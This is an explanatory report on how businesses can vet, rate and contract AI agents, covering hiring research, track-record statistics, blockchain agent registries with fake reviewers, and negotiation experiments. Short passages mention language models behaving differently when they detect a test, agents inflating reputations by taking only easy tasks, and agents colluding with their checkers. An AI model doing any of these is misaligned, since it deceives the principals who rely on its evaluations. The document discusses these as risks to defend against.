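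Research on hiring people cautiously supports trials. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed decades of studies that compared selection methods with later job performance. The usual measure is a correlation, where 0 means the method predicts nothing and 1 means it predicts perfectly. The paper estimated a correlation of 0.42 for structured interviews, in which interviewers ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers on a fixed scale. The estimate was 0.33 for work samples, in which candidates do part of the job, 0.19 for unstructured interviews, and below 0.1 for years of experience.

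An influential 1998 review reported higher correlations with job performance, 0.54 for work samples and 0.51 for structured interviews. Sackett and colleagues' figures are lower because they think earlier researchers overcorrected for the lack of data on how rejected applicants would have performed. Even the best method on their list, with a correlation of 0.42, accounts for only about 18% of the variation in performance.

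The order may well be different for AI agents. A structured interview asks people what they did or would do, and a language model can answer fluently whatever it does in practice. The models in Su and Cardie's study, for example, recognised most ambiguous questions when asked about them but rarely sought clarification when answering one. A work sample shows what the agent does, and the company can repeat it as often as it likes. Nobody has measured the correlations for AI agents on a scale comparable to the research on human hiring, so the order for them remains uncertain.

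### What a track record can prove

A track record shows how a candidate did on its own past tasks, so it resembles a long trial that someone else paid for. Suppose one AI agent has completed all 20 of its invoice jobs, a perfect score, and another has completed 480 out of 500, a score of 96%.

To compare them, the company needs a starting assumption about agents it knows nothing about. A simple choice is the uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before any results come in. Probability theory then gives the chance that the next task succeeds:

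expected success rate = (successes + 1) / (tasks + 2)

This is 21/22 (95.5%) for the short record and 481/502 (95.8%) for the long one, so the agent with 20 failures scores slightly higher.

The two records differ much more in the failure rates they rule out. An agent that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of completing 20 tasks in a row, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. At 95% confidence, the perfect record is therefore compatible with any failure rate up to about 14%. By the same calculation, it takes 299 faultless tasks to support a failure rate below 1%, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05. As a rule of thumb, the highest failure rate compatible with a faultless record is three divided by the number of tasks.

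| Record | Expected success rate | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence | Chance that the agent fails more than one task in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 95.5% | 13.9% | 11% |
| 480 of 500 | 95.8% | 5.8% | Almost none |
| 299 of 299 | 99.7% | 1.0% | Almost none |

The first and last columns of figures use the uniform prior, while the middle one needs no prior. An agent with one failure needs about 473 tasks to support a failure rate below 1%, compared with 299 for an agent with no failures.

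The starting assumption matters most for short records. If the company knows that agents of this kind usually succeed about 95% of the time, it might add 19 successes and one failure to each record. The expected success rate is then 39/40 (97.5%) for the short record and 499/520 (96.0%) for the long one, which reverses the ranking. A company that cares mainly about the average could reasonably choose the agent with the short record. One that could not survive a failure rate of 10% should choose the agent with the long record under either assumption.

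The best record among many candidates also tends to overstate that candidate's ability. Suppose 20 agents each succeed 90% of the time and each has done 20 tasks. The chance that at least one of them has a perfect record is over 90%, and a company that hires that one has mostly selected for luck. A single operator can produce the same effect by running many batches of tasks and advertising only the best one. The company should ask for every result over a stated period and treat any gap as a warning.

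### When past results mislead

The calculations assume that the next task resembles the past ones and that the same agent will do it. The second assumption is usually safe for people in the short run, but an operator can replace the language model behind an AI agent without changing the agent's name or description. The 500 results then belong to a different system. Under Mittal's proposal, a change of version cancels the earlier evidence and triggers new tests. This works only if the operator discloses the change, so the company should also repeat a few trial invoices at intervals and look for a sudden shift in the results.

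An agent could also inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, as Tomašev and colleagues warn. Suppose an agent gets 99% of plain invoices right but only 60% of awkward ones, such as those with several currencies. If just ten of its 500 past invoices were awkward, it will have got about 491 right, or 98%. If 30% of the company's invoices are awkward, the agent will get only about 87% of them all right. The company could have predicted this by asking for results broken down by type of invoice.

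A principal may learn little about how well a candidate does one kind of work from its long record in another. In Tang and colleagues' market, several of the ten tools for Amazon data specialised in reviews, search results or bestseller lists and could answer few or none of the questions about individual products. Even within one kind of work, similar tasks add less information than their number suggests. An agent's results on 500 invoices in one supplier's layout show how well it reads that layout, but hardly anything about how well it would read another supplier's.

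Finally, some language models behave differently when they detect a test, and an operator can run a better model for the trial than for the job. Adding more recognisable trial tasks solves neither problem, because the agent can perform equally well on all of them. The company has to make the trial look like ordinary work, with real file names, normal deadlines and no announcement, or mix invoices with known answers into the real ones after the work has begun.

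A company with no results of its own can use ratings pooled from other clients, though some of the reviewers may be fake. It can also start collecting results itself.

### Letting authority grow with the evidence

The company cannot afford enough vetting to establish in advance whether an agent can handle all 10,000 invoices, but it can hire the agent on a small scale, check everything, and give it more authority as the results come in. Starting small also helps newcomers get hired, since an agent without a record can never acquire one if every principal demands one.

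A company can use an agent's record of faultless work to decide how many invoices to give it before the next review. Suppose an average error costs $50 to correct, and the company will accept an expected loss of up to $500 between reviews. After 20 faultless invoices, the failure rate could still be 14%, so the next batch should contain no more than about 70. The limit rises to about 340 after 100 faultless invoices and about 1,000 after 300. Each batch can be roughly three times as long as the faultless record before it. Only checked invoices count towards that record, because an unchecked one may contain an error that nobody has found.

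An agent's authority also includes what it may access. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents could hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work, based on their credentials or reputation. For high-stakes work, they would get access only when a task needs it and lose it when the task ends. An agent that delegates part of its work could pass on only the permissions needed for that part, and a sudden drop in its reputation would cancel its access along the whole delegation chain.

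In the invoice job, the agent might begin by reading scans and drafting entries that staff post to the ledger. After 300 invoices without an error, including a fair share of awkward ones, it could post entries itself. If the operator changes the model, the agent goes back to drafting. It also starts with drafts for any new kind of document, such as customs declarations, whatever its record on ordinary invoices.

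Gradual expansion works best when mistakes are small and cost about the same from task to task. It gives less protection against an agent, or an operator, that behaves well on low-value tasks and waits for a high-value one. Three hundred correct stationery bills do not show how the agent will handle a $200,000 payment, and the average cost of an error does not show how much the company could lose on that payment. The company should therefore cap the value of any single payment as well as the size of the batch, and the financial controller should keep approving changes to suppliers' bank details however good the agent's record becomes.

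## When can pooled ratings from other principals be trusted?

A company that has never worked with an agent can ask clients who have. A reputation system collects these clients' reports and shows them to prospective clients. The reports help a principal choose an agent, which reduces the problem of hidden information. They also reduce the problem of hidden action, because poor work can damage an agent's reputation. An agent that expects a public review has a reason to take care over the invoice company's 10,000 invoices even if the company will never hire it again.

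Ratings are informative only if they reflect how well agents worked. To deter bad work, they must also follow the agent from one job to the next, and clients must act on them. Research on human markets shows how far each condition holds. A registry of AI agents that opened in January 2026 shows what happens when almost none of them hold.

### What a good name is worth

The value of a reputation is hard to measure because sellers with good ratings usually also write better descriptions, answer questions faster and offer better goods. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) addressed this problem by having one person sell under several names. John Swanson, a vintage postcard dealer and co-author of the study, had an eBay account with a net score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts with no ratings and prepared 200 matched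 pairs of postcard lots. One lot in each pair was randomly assigned to his established account and the other to a new one. He sold the two lots in different weeks and gave the same service under every name.

In the 198 usable pairs, the established account sold 63% of its lots and the new accounts 56%. Buyers were willing to pay the established seller an estimated 8.1% more, but the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval from about −1% to 18.5%). Some of the premium may also have come from bidders' past dealings with Swanson, because 23 of the established account's 137 bidders had left feedback for him before, compared with 13 of the new accounts' 121.

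A premium of this size deters cheating only if the agent expects enough future work. Suppose it also applied to bookkeeping jobs worth $1,000 each, so that a good reputation earned an agent an extra $81 per job. If an agent could save $2,000 by skimping on one large job but would lose the premium for doing so, it would need to expect about 25 more jobs before honesty paid better.

Buyers punished bad ratings less than they rewarded good ones. In a second experiment, the researchers bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two complaints that the goods were not as described. In 35 further pairs of lots, the accounts with complaints sold 40% of their lots and those without sold 46%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the two lots in a pair did not fetch the same price, the account with complaints did better slightly more often.

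Buyers had reason to heed the complaints, since earlier eBay data linked them to further ones. Among sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 0.71% of sales led to a neutral or negative rating when the seller's record was clean, and 2.50% when it already contained one such rating. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers never opened the page with the details. At the time, eBay's listings showed only the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, so a seller with 14 positives and two negatives looked much like one with 12 positives. A later study by other economists found that negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying the percentage of positive ones.

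### Why ratings drift upwards

Ratings also become less informative when clients are reluctant to give bad ones. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large online labour market where employers rate freelancers from one to five stars. The share of freelancers' ratings that were five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Average ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces for which they could get data over time.

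To test whether the freelancers had improved, the researchers compared the star ratings with two other measures of employers' satisfaction. For ten months, the platform also asked employers for a private rating that neither the freelancer nor other employers would see. The private ratings fell while the public ones for the same jobs rose. For the second measure, the researchers trained a model on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the written comments, then applied it to later reviews. The comments had become more positive, but not by enough to explain the rise in stars. More than half of the rise came from employers lowering their standards.

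Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% gave four or more stars in public. Some told the platform that they feared retaliation, and others did not want to harm someone's livelihood. This reluctance reinforces itself, because once most freelancers have five stars, a freelancer can lose work over a four-star rating. Considerate employers therefore give five, which makes four look even worse.

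The platform then began showing future employers averages of the private ratings, grouped so that freelancers usually could not tell who had given them which rating. These ratings immediately began to rise, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. Anonymity had removed the fear of retaliation, but employers still knew that a low rating would hurt the freelancer. Filippas and colleagues conclude that giving ratings consequences is in tension with keeping them informative. A low rating deters bad work because it can harm the agent, but that harm also makes principals reluctant to give one.

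The invoice company learns little from an average of 4.8 stars until it knows what other agents on the same platform received in the same year. If 85% of ratings are perfect, 4.8 may be below the norm. Written comments deserve more weight than stars, and a former client's answer to a direct question, such as whether it would hire the agent again, deserves more still.

### Who pays for the first review

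The cold-start problem is that newcomers struggle to get a first job because they have no record. An employer who hires a novice bears the risk of bad work, while much of the benefit of discovering that the novice is good goes to the novice and later employers. If novices cannot compensate employers for the risk, employers will hire too few of them.

For *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2014) invited data-entry workers on the freelance site oDesk to apply for ten-hour jobs. Of the 3,767 who applied asking for $3 an hour or less, Pallais hired 952 at random and gave each either a detailed or a brief public evaluation. Being hired substantially improved workers' later employment compared with the applicants who were not chosen, and a detailed evaluation improved it further. Under plausible assumptions, the benefits to the market exceeded the cost of the experiment,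 which suggests that some capable people had been out of work only because nobody knew they were capable.

Operators of AI agents can get a first review more easily than these workers could. Running an agent on a first batch of invoices costs little, so its operator can offer the job free in exchange for an honest review, or pay a client to try the agent. A dishonest operator can also write the review itself, without a client.

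### Starting again under a new name

Swanson's seven accounts show how easily one party can appear as several. Anyone who can open a new account can also abandon an old one, which limits how much they can lose from bad ratings. Suppose an agent would earn $500 less over its first months as a newcomer than it would with its current record. A bad review can then cost it at most $500, because an agent facing a larger loss will switch to a new account.

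Clients can discourage sellers with bad ratings from starting over as newcomers by treating all newcomers worse, for example by paying them less or giving them only small jobs. Resnick and colleagues, citing Friedman and Resnick (2001), note that buyers have to impose some such disadvantage if starting over is easy. The disadvantage also falls on honest newcomers, such as the freelancers in Pallais's experiment. Making entry easier for them would also make it easier for a cheat to return.

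A party can also use its extra accounts, which researchers call Sybil identities, to write reviews. These accounts can praise their owner's agent, criticize a competitor or give each other histories that make them look like ordinary clients. A rating system that treats each account as a separate reviewer then counts one opinion many times. A program can run thousands of convincing accounts, while a person needs some time to run dozens.

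### A public registry for AI agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains, which are public databases that many computers keep in identical copies so that no single company controls them. It went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026 and on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. The standard is meant to help agents that have never dealt with each other decide whether to do business, and it defines three registries:

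- The Identity Registry gives each agent a permanent number and a link to a file that describes its services.
- The Reputation Registry stores feedback, which any account may give except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators.
- The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every entry on the three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. They found no working Validation Registry, which is the part of the standard designed to provide the strongest evidence. The other two registries held 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 feedback records.

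| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removal of flagged records | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
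| Median cost of submitting one rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Most registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a description. On BNB Smart Chain most had one, but many descriptions were copies. The same description of a trading agent appeared for 49,187 agents, almost all of them on that blockchain. The 3% to 15% in the table overstates the share of working agents, because it includes any agent whose file lists a service, whether or not the service works as described. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found the same pattern among the first 10,000 agents, all registered within eight hours. Only 72 had a description that Liu could retrieve and read, and one account had written 65.8% of the feedback.

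Little of the feedback was linked to any business between reviewer and agent. Reviewers can attach proof of payment or a reference to a task, but hardly any did, so Xiong and colleagues looked for payments themselves. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent a payment of the type used by x402, a common protocol that programs use to pay for online services. The others may have paid another way, but nothing in the registry shows that they did.

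The scores also didn't all measure the same thing. The registry lets reviewers enter almost any number and choose its label. Some reviewers entered an agent's revenue in dollars. On Ethereum, those who used the label "review" mixed a five-point scale with a 100-point scale, so a top mark on the first could look like a terrible mark on the second. Xiong and colleagues compared the scores of 159 agents that were rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and found no correlation between the two chains.

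The standard's designers warned that fake accounts could distort the raw average, and they expected other services to select trustworthy reviewers. Such services had barely begun to appear, so an AI agent that consulted the registry in May would have had to filter the reviewers itself.

### What removing suspicious reviewers leaves

Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing money. A new blockchain account needs a small sum for transaction fees, which someone has to send. If the first money in several reviewers' accounts led back to the same source, the researchers flagged all of those reviewers.

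Shared funding is only an indirect sign of coordination, because an exchange where people buy digital currency may be the first to send money to thousands of customers who have never met. But the reviewers' behaviour often suggested coordination too. On BNB Smart Chain, one account had funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, nearly three quarters of all the feedback there. On Base, the researchers traced 80 accounts to one operator. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never did anything again.

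This pattern strongly suggests automation, though it does not prove an intent to deceive. A monitoring service that tested every agent and posted the results from several accounts might produce a similar pattern. A client should still count that service's ratings as one opinion.

On BNB Smart Chain and Base, removing the flagged records left most rated agents with no rating. Among agents that still had some feedback, the median score fell by 11 points on Ethereum, rose by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and hardly moved on Base. The flagged reviewers had therefore been inflating scores on Ethereum, where the drop was larger for agents that listed a service, which are the ones a client might hire. The study did not examine whether any client lost money by relying on the scores.

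### The price of a better score

An attacker can move an average with one extreme rating if the system accepts it. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero.

Limiting ratings to a range from 0 to 100 prevents that, but an attacker can still add top ratings until the average reaches whatever threshold clients use. The number it needs, rounded up, is

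top ratings needed = existing ratings × (threshold − current average) / (ceiling − threshold)

Suppose an invoice agent has 20 ratings averaging 84 out of 100, and clients consider only agents with an average of at least 90. To reach 90, its operator needs 20 × (90 − 84) / (100 − 90) = 12 ratings of 100. At the median fees in the table, these would cost about 3 cents on Base and 66 cents on Ethereum.

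The price of buying enough fake ratings rises only in proportion to the number of honest ones. With 200 honest ratings and the same average, the operator would need 120 fake ones, which would cost about 32 cents on Base. Most agents in the registry had so few ratings that the typical one needed a single top rating to reach 90.

There was also little money to steal. Among the agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received 70 cents in total. That is still 259 times the cost of a rating, and the ratio would get worse if agents won jobs worth thousands of dollars while the cost of a rating stayed the same.

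### Repairs to the rating system

Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes, which work best together. The simplest is to replace the average with the median, the middle value when the ratings are in order. One absurd number then has almost no effect, and an attacker has to supply about half of all ratings to control the result. If all 20 of the invoice agent's honest ratings were exactly 84, its operator would need 20 fake ratings of 100 to lift the median above 90, compared with 12 to lift the average to 90. Those 20 ratings would cost about 5 cents on Base, so the median offers little protection where ratings are nearly free. Flagged records already made up 92.6% of the total there, so in many cases they would determine the median too.

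A median also hides complaints. In a market where 85% of ratings are perfect, almost every agent has a median of five stars, including one that fails badly on one job in ten. The invoice company needs to see the share of bad outcomes as well as the median.

Another fix is to limit how much one reviewer's ratings count. On Base, one account had rated the same agent 1,181 times. A limit of one rating per client would stop that, but an attacker can spread its ratings over new accounts. The researchers therefore suggest grouping accounts funded from the same source and limiting each group. A careful attacker could avoid being grouped by funding its accounts through separate routes, and real clients who use the same exchange might have their ratings counted as one.

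Tying each rating to a payment looks more promising, if someone verifies the payment. Reviewers can currently write anything in the proof field, and on Base 92.6% of the records that claimed a payment were flagged, the same share as for records with no evidence. A registry could instead check that the reviewer had paid the agent's own account before giving the rating.

Even a deal with a real payment can be a sham if the same person is on both sides. eBay accepted feedback only after a completed auction, yet Resnick and colleagues could still plant complaints by buying from their own accounts. An attacker loses only the platform's commission on such a deal, since the rest of the money comes back. If the invoice agent's operator staged 12 jobs at $50 each on a platform that charges 10%, it would get back $540 of the $600 and pay $60 for its 12 ratings. That is far more than 3 cents, but still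 cheap for an operator hoping to win a $5,000 contract. Xiong and colleagues add that the cost of influence should rise with what is at stake. A reviewer might put up a deposit that it loses if a dispute shows the rating was false, or ratings might count in proportion to the money paid.

### Limiting the loss instead of the lie

Detecting every fake reviewer may be impossible, so Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, limit how much money the fakes can attract. Their system replaces a public score with a network in which each participant extends a dollar amount of trust to others it has reason to trust. A client can pay a provider only if one or more chains of these links can together carry the amount.

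Suppose the invoice company has extended $3,000 of trust to an accounting firm, and the firm has extended $2,000 to an AI agent. The company can then pay the agent up to $2,000. Paying the full amount reserves $2,000 on both links, so nobody else can use that trust until the reservation ends. If the company is satisfied, the reservation ends and the company gets a direct link of $2,000 to the agent. If it complains, both links permanently lose $2,000, which leaves $1,000 between the company and the accounting firm and nothing between the firm and the agent. If the company gives no feedback before a deadline, the reservation ends without creating new trust.

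An attacker gains nothing in this system by having its fake accounts trust one another. If honest participants have extended $20 in total to accounts that the attacker controls, they can have at most $20 at risk with it at any moment, however many accounts it has. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this in tests with up to 10,000 fake accounts. Under two simpler policies, one counting positive ratings and the other the value of reported dealings, the money at risk grew in step with the number of fake accounts. The limit follows from the system's design, so the tests mainly show that the program implements it correctly.

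A new provider can pay a non-refundable fee to receive an equal amount of trust from one of the founding participants. A $100 fee, for example, lets it hold up to $100 of clients' payments at a time until satisfied clients extend more trust. The fee puts an explicit price on being new, and an attacker has to pay it again to get separate trust for each new identity.

The guarantee has important gaps. It limits only the amount at risk at any one moment, so an attacker that keeps regaining trust can steal repeatedly. For instance, if a client doesn't notice bad work before the deadline, the system restores the trust and the provider can use it again. Dishonest clients can also do damage by complaining about good work. When a chain may have up to six links, they can destroy up to $5 of trust between honest participants for every $1 they have paid honest participants. The scheme also depends on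 the founding participants being honest, so someone has to choose them well, even though the market is supposed to need no central authority.

There may also be too little trust between participants at present. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 participants from real Ethereum transactions and sampled 100 payments. The network could not have carried 44 of them by any route, and only 50 went through even under the loosest limits tested. In a denser artificial network with 8,192 participants, nearly all payments went through when the system could combine two chains of up to eight links. By October 2026, more than 550,000 AI agents had registered on blockchain markets, but registration alone does not create trust between them.

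For the invoice company, the larger problem is that AgentValve limits only what the company can lose by paying the agent. An agent with access to the company's bank account could lose the company far more than its $2,000 fee. The system also doesn't show which of two honest agents is better at matching invoices.

### Separate records for separate work

A single score can mislead even when every reviewer is honest, because clients hire agents for different work and some check it more carefully than others. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a separate reputation card for each type of task. A result counts for more if it is recent and if the check behind it was thorough and hard to fool. For example, a result checked by an expert counts for more than one checked by an automatic test. The card determines which jobs the agent may take, what data it may see, how large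 a deposit it must put up and how closely someone will check its work.

Chishti and colleagues give the example of a security audit of a program that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with 92% success, according to automated tests, plus ten security audits that only scanning software has checked. A newer agent has 50 debugging tasks with 88% success and 30 security audits with 85% success, all reviewed by experts. A single score would probably favour the first agent, which has more tasks and a higher success rate. Chishti and colleagues ignore the debugging results and favour the second, because experts confirmed its work on security audits.

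Tomašev and colleagues make a similar proposal, in which an agent's reputation is a portfolio of signed credentials for particular skills. They would also rate how an agent works, for example whether it explains its reasoning clearly and follows agreed procedures. A tamper-proof ledger alone would not be enough, since it prevents records from being altered but doesn't ensure that they are accurate.

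Neither proposal includes an experiment, and AgentReputation leaves its hardest problems unsolved. There is no accepted way to measure how thorough a check was, so someone would have to decide how many automatic tests equal one expert review. An agent could also conspire with its checker to approve bad results. Chishti and colleagues suggest assigning checkers at random and having a second one repeat important checks, which adds work to each rating.

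The invoice company can apply the same idea without waiting for a new system. It can set aside an agent's reviews from clients with a different kind of work and ask the other clients how they checked the results. It learns about accuracy from a client that compared 200 entries with the original invoices, but only about punctuality from one that gave five stars because the file arrived on time.

Dividing records this way makes the cold-start problem worse, since an agent with 500 reviews for invoices is a newcomer again when it first handles customs declarations. Chishti and colleagues suggest larger deposits, low-risk first jobs or demonstration tasks for such agents, but do not say how to balance them. For the invoice company, a demonstration is the cheapest option. The company can give an unrated agent the same 200 test invoices it gives other agents, and the result does not depend on anyone's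 reviews.

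## What goes into the contract, and who gains when AI agents negotiate it?

After choosing a candidate, the invoice company has to agree on terms with it. The specification already covers the work and the tests. The contract adds the price, the deadline, what the agent may access and what each side owes if the job goes wrong. Either side can leave the negotiation to an AI agent, and in experiments the choice of AI agent has changed the price.

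### The terms and what they prevent

Suppose the company hires the operator of an AI agent for $5,000. A short contract could look like this:

| Term | Clause in the invoice contract | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Deliverable and acceptance test | The operator delivers 10,000 reconciled invoices. The company accepts them if they pass the tests in the specification. | Arguments about whether the work is finished |
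| Budget and deadline | The company pays $5,000 within 14 days of acceptance. The operator bears all computing costs and finishes within 30 days. | Surprise bills and endless delays |
| Data access | The agent may read invoices, orders and delivery notes, and draft ledger entries. It may not make payments. The operator deletes its copies within 30 days of finishing. | Leaks and unauthorised payments |
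| Subcontracting | The operator may pass on only the reading of scans, and only to firms the company has approved. It answers for their mistakes. | Strangers handling the company's data |
| Progress reports | After each batch, the operator reports the number of matched, duplicate and unmatched invoices, and any change of model. | Problems that surface only at the end |
| Cancellation | The company may stop after any batch. It then pays for the accepted batches, plus $300 for set-up. | The company having to continue with a failing agent, or the operator losing its set-up costs |
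| Renegotiation | If more than 3,000 invoices are in a foreign currency or lack an order, the price rises by 40 cents for each extra one. Any other change needs both sides' written consent. | Either side exploiting the other once switching has become expensive |
| Remedies | The operator corrects errors free of charge and repays any double payment they cause, up to $20,000. | Mistakes that cost the operator nothing |

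The renegotiation clause guards against hold-ups, in which one side demands better terms once the other has invested too much to walk away. Agreeing in advance on a price for the most likely change removes the main pretext for such demands.

The cap on repayments is a compromise, because without one a careful operator might refuse the job and a careless one might promise money it doesn't have. A flat price is the simplest choice, but the company could instead tie part of the payment to results.

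### Limits that software can enforce

In late 2025, an engineering team deployed a research system made up of four AI agents, and two of them got stuck asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, use this case to argue for contracts that a program can check while the agent is working. They write a contract as

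C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

and define the seven parts as follows:

- I is the input the agent receives, such as scans and orders.
- O is the required output, including its format and minimum quality.
- S is the set of skills and tools the agent may use.
- R is the budget for each resource, such as tokens, web searches or dollars.
- T is the start time and the maximum duration.
- Φ is the list of success criteria, each with a weight.
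- Ψ is the list of events that end the contract, such as a spent budget or a cancellation.

The agent fulfils the contract when the weights of the criteria it has met add up to at least an agreed threshold. If five tests have a weight of 0.2 each and the threshold is 0.8, an agent can fail the test for duplicate invoices and still fulfil the contract. If there are tests that the agent must not fail, the company would have to set the threshold at 1.

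An agent can also issue subcontracts with the same seven parts, as long as their combined budgets stay within its own. If the invoice agent has 10 million tokens and keeps 10% in reserve, it can divide the other 9 million among the agents that read, match and post. Any tokens they don't use go back into a shared pool.

Ye and Tan tested contracts on 70 programming problems, with one AI agent writing code and another reviewing it. The pair used an average of 3,461 tokens per problem with a contract and 34,606 without one. They solved 37 problems with a contract and 42 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

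The contract probably accounts for only part of the saving. It allowed three rounds of revision, while the condition without a contract allowed six, and common agent software already lets users limit rounds. Token use without a contract also varied so widely that a few runaway attempts probably account for much of the gap. Stopping such attempts is still useful, as the $47,000 bill suggests.

Software cannot enforce the budget exactly, because the number of tokens used by a call to the model is available only when the call ends. In another of Ye and Tan's tests, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the program stopped it. The seven parts also omit renegotiation and what either side owes after a breach, so the company would still have to put those terms into words.

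### Agreements in code and in conversation

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares the two forms in a board game for two AI players. The board is a four-by-four grid of mostly red and blue squares. A player uses up a chip of the matching colour to enter a square, but one player starts with red chips and the other with blue. Reaching the goal is worth 20 points and each unused chip is worth 5, so a player loses points by helping the other.

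Without a contract, the players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to pay. Across six language models, an average of 32% of these promises failed when they came due, because the player either refused to pay or had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

In one version of the game, the players first negotiated a contract, which a separate model turned into a list of squares and who would pay for each. Both players had to confirm the list. A program then made the payments, and a player that could not pay lost all its points. In a second version, the separate model made no list. Before each move, it reread the whole negotiation and decided whether the agreement covered that move.

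On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both reached the goal in 79% of games with a coded contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with a conversational one. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the players needed four between them, so they usually had to make further deals. Players with conversational contracts proposed only 1.4 further deals per game, compared with 3.0 for those with coded ones. Players with conversational contracts often gave the existing contract as a reason for declining to trade, even though it was not enough to get both players to the goal.

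The experiment does not show that code is better than plain English, because the conversational contract was a transcript rather than a drafted document. Some of the benefit may have come from a short list that both players had confirmed. The models were also fairly old and played only against copies of themselves. But the invoice company can easily act on the result by putting the final terms in one document and giving no force to the emails that led to them.

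What the players could trade also affected who gained. On boards where one player could finish alone, coded contracts about squares raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. In a version where the players negotiated over points instead, the contract promised points to only one of them on 39% of those boards.

### How much there is to bargain over

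A party's reservation value is the worst price at which it would still prefer a deal to no deal. Suppose doing the invoices in-house would cost the company $8,000, so it would pay an outside agent up to that amount. The operator's costs are $3,000, and it would refuse anything less. The difference between the two reservation values is the bargaining surplus:

surplus = $8,000 − $3,000 = $5,000

Any price between $3,000 and $8,000 leaves both sides better off, and the price determines how they share the $5,000 total gain. At a price of $5,000, the company gains $3,000 and the operator $2,000. At $7,500, the company gains only $500.

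Each side's reservation value depends on its alternatives. If a second operator offers equally good work for $6,000, the company will no longer pay the first one more than that. Its worst outcome has improved by $2,000 before bargaining begins. Each side therefore has a reason to look for alternatives and to keep its limit secret.

### Better models get better prices

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested bargaining between AI agents over real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office, for under ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee had a $100 budget. Claude agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office's Slack without consulting anyone. In the version that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

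Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These gaps are about 13% and 12% of the mean price, $20.05. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents.

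The price estimates come from deals the agents chose to make. Anthropic notes that these estimates may overstate the difference if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

The employees hardly noticed any of this. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. A seller who gets $38 for a broken bike may be satisfied because they can't tell from the deal that another agent could have got $65.

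Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to the prices it obtained or its chance of selling. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel in which employees in six offices exchanged books, also found that the model affected outcomes more than the instructions did. The larger problem, which a better negotiator would not solve, was that the agents knew too little about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of the books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

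An earlier simulation, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern in prices when nine older models bargained over cars, electronics and houses. When weaker models sold to DeepSeek-R1, they received 7% to 14% less than DeepSeek-R1 did when selling to a copy of itself. When they bought from it, they paid only 1% to 2% more. These figures are based on estimated wholesale costs and only 39 sets of comparable deals, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

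### Ability does not decide everything

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) complicates the suggestion from these results that a principal should simply buy the most capable negotiator. The paper studies 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40. The two have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment.

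Liang and Xu compared the results with what game theory predicts for perfectly rational bargainers. Much depends on patience, which the researchers represent with a discount factor, δ. A δ of 0.9 means that a deal made one round later is worth only 90% as much to that party. In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein solved the simpler case in which neither side has private information. The first proposer offers just enough that the other side gains nothing by waiting to make a counteroffer, which gives the proposer this share of the surplus:

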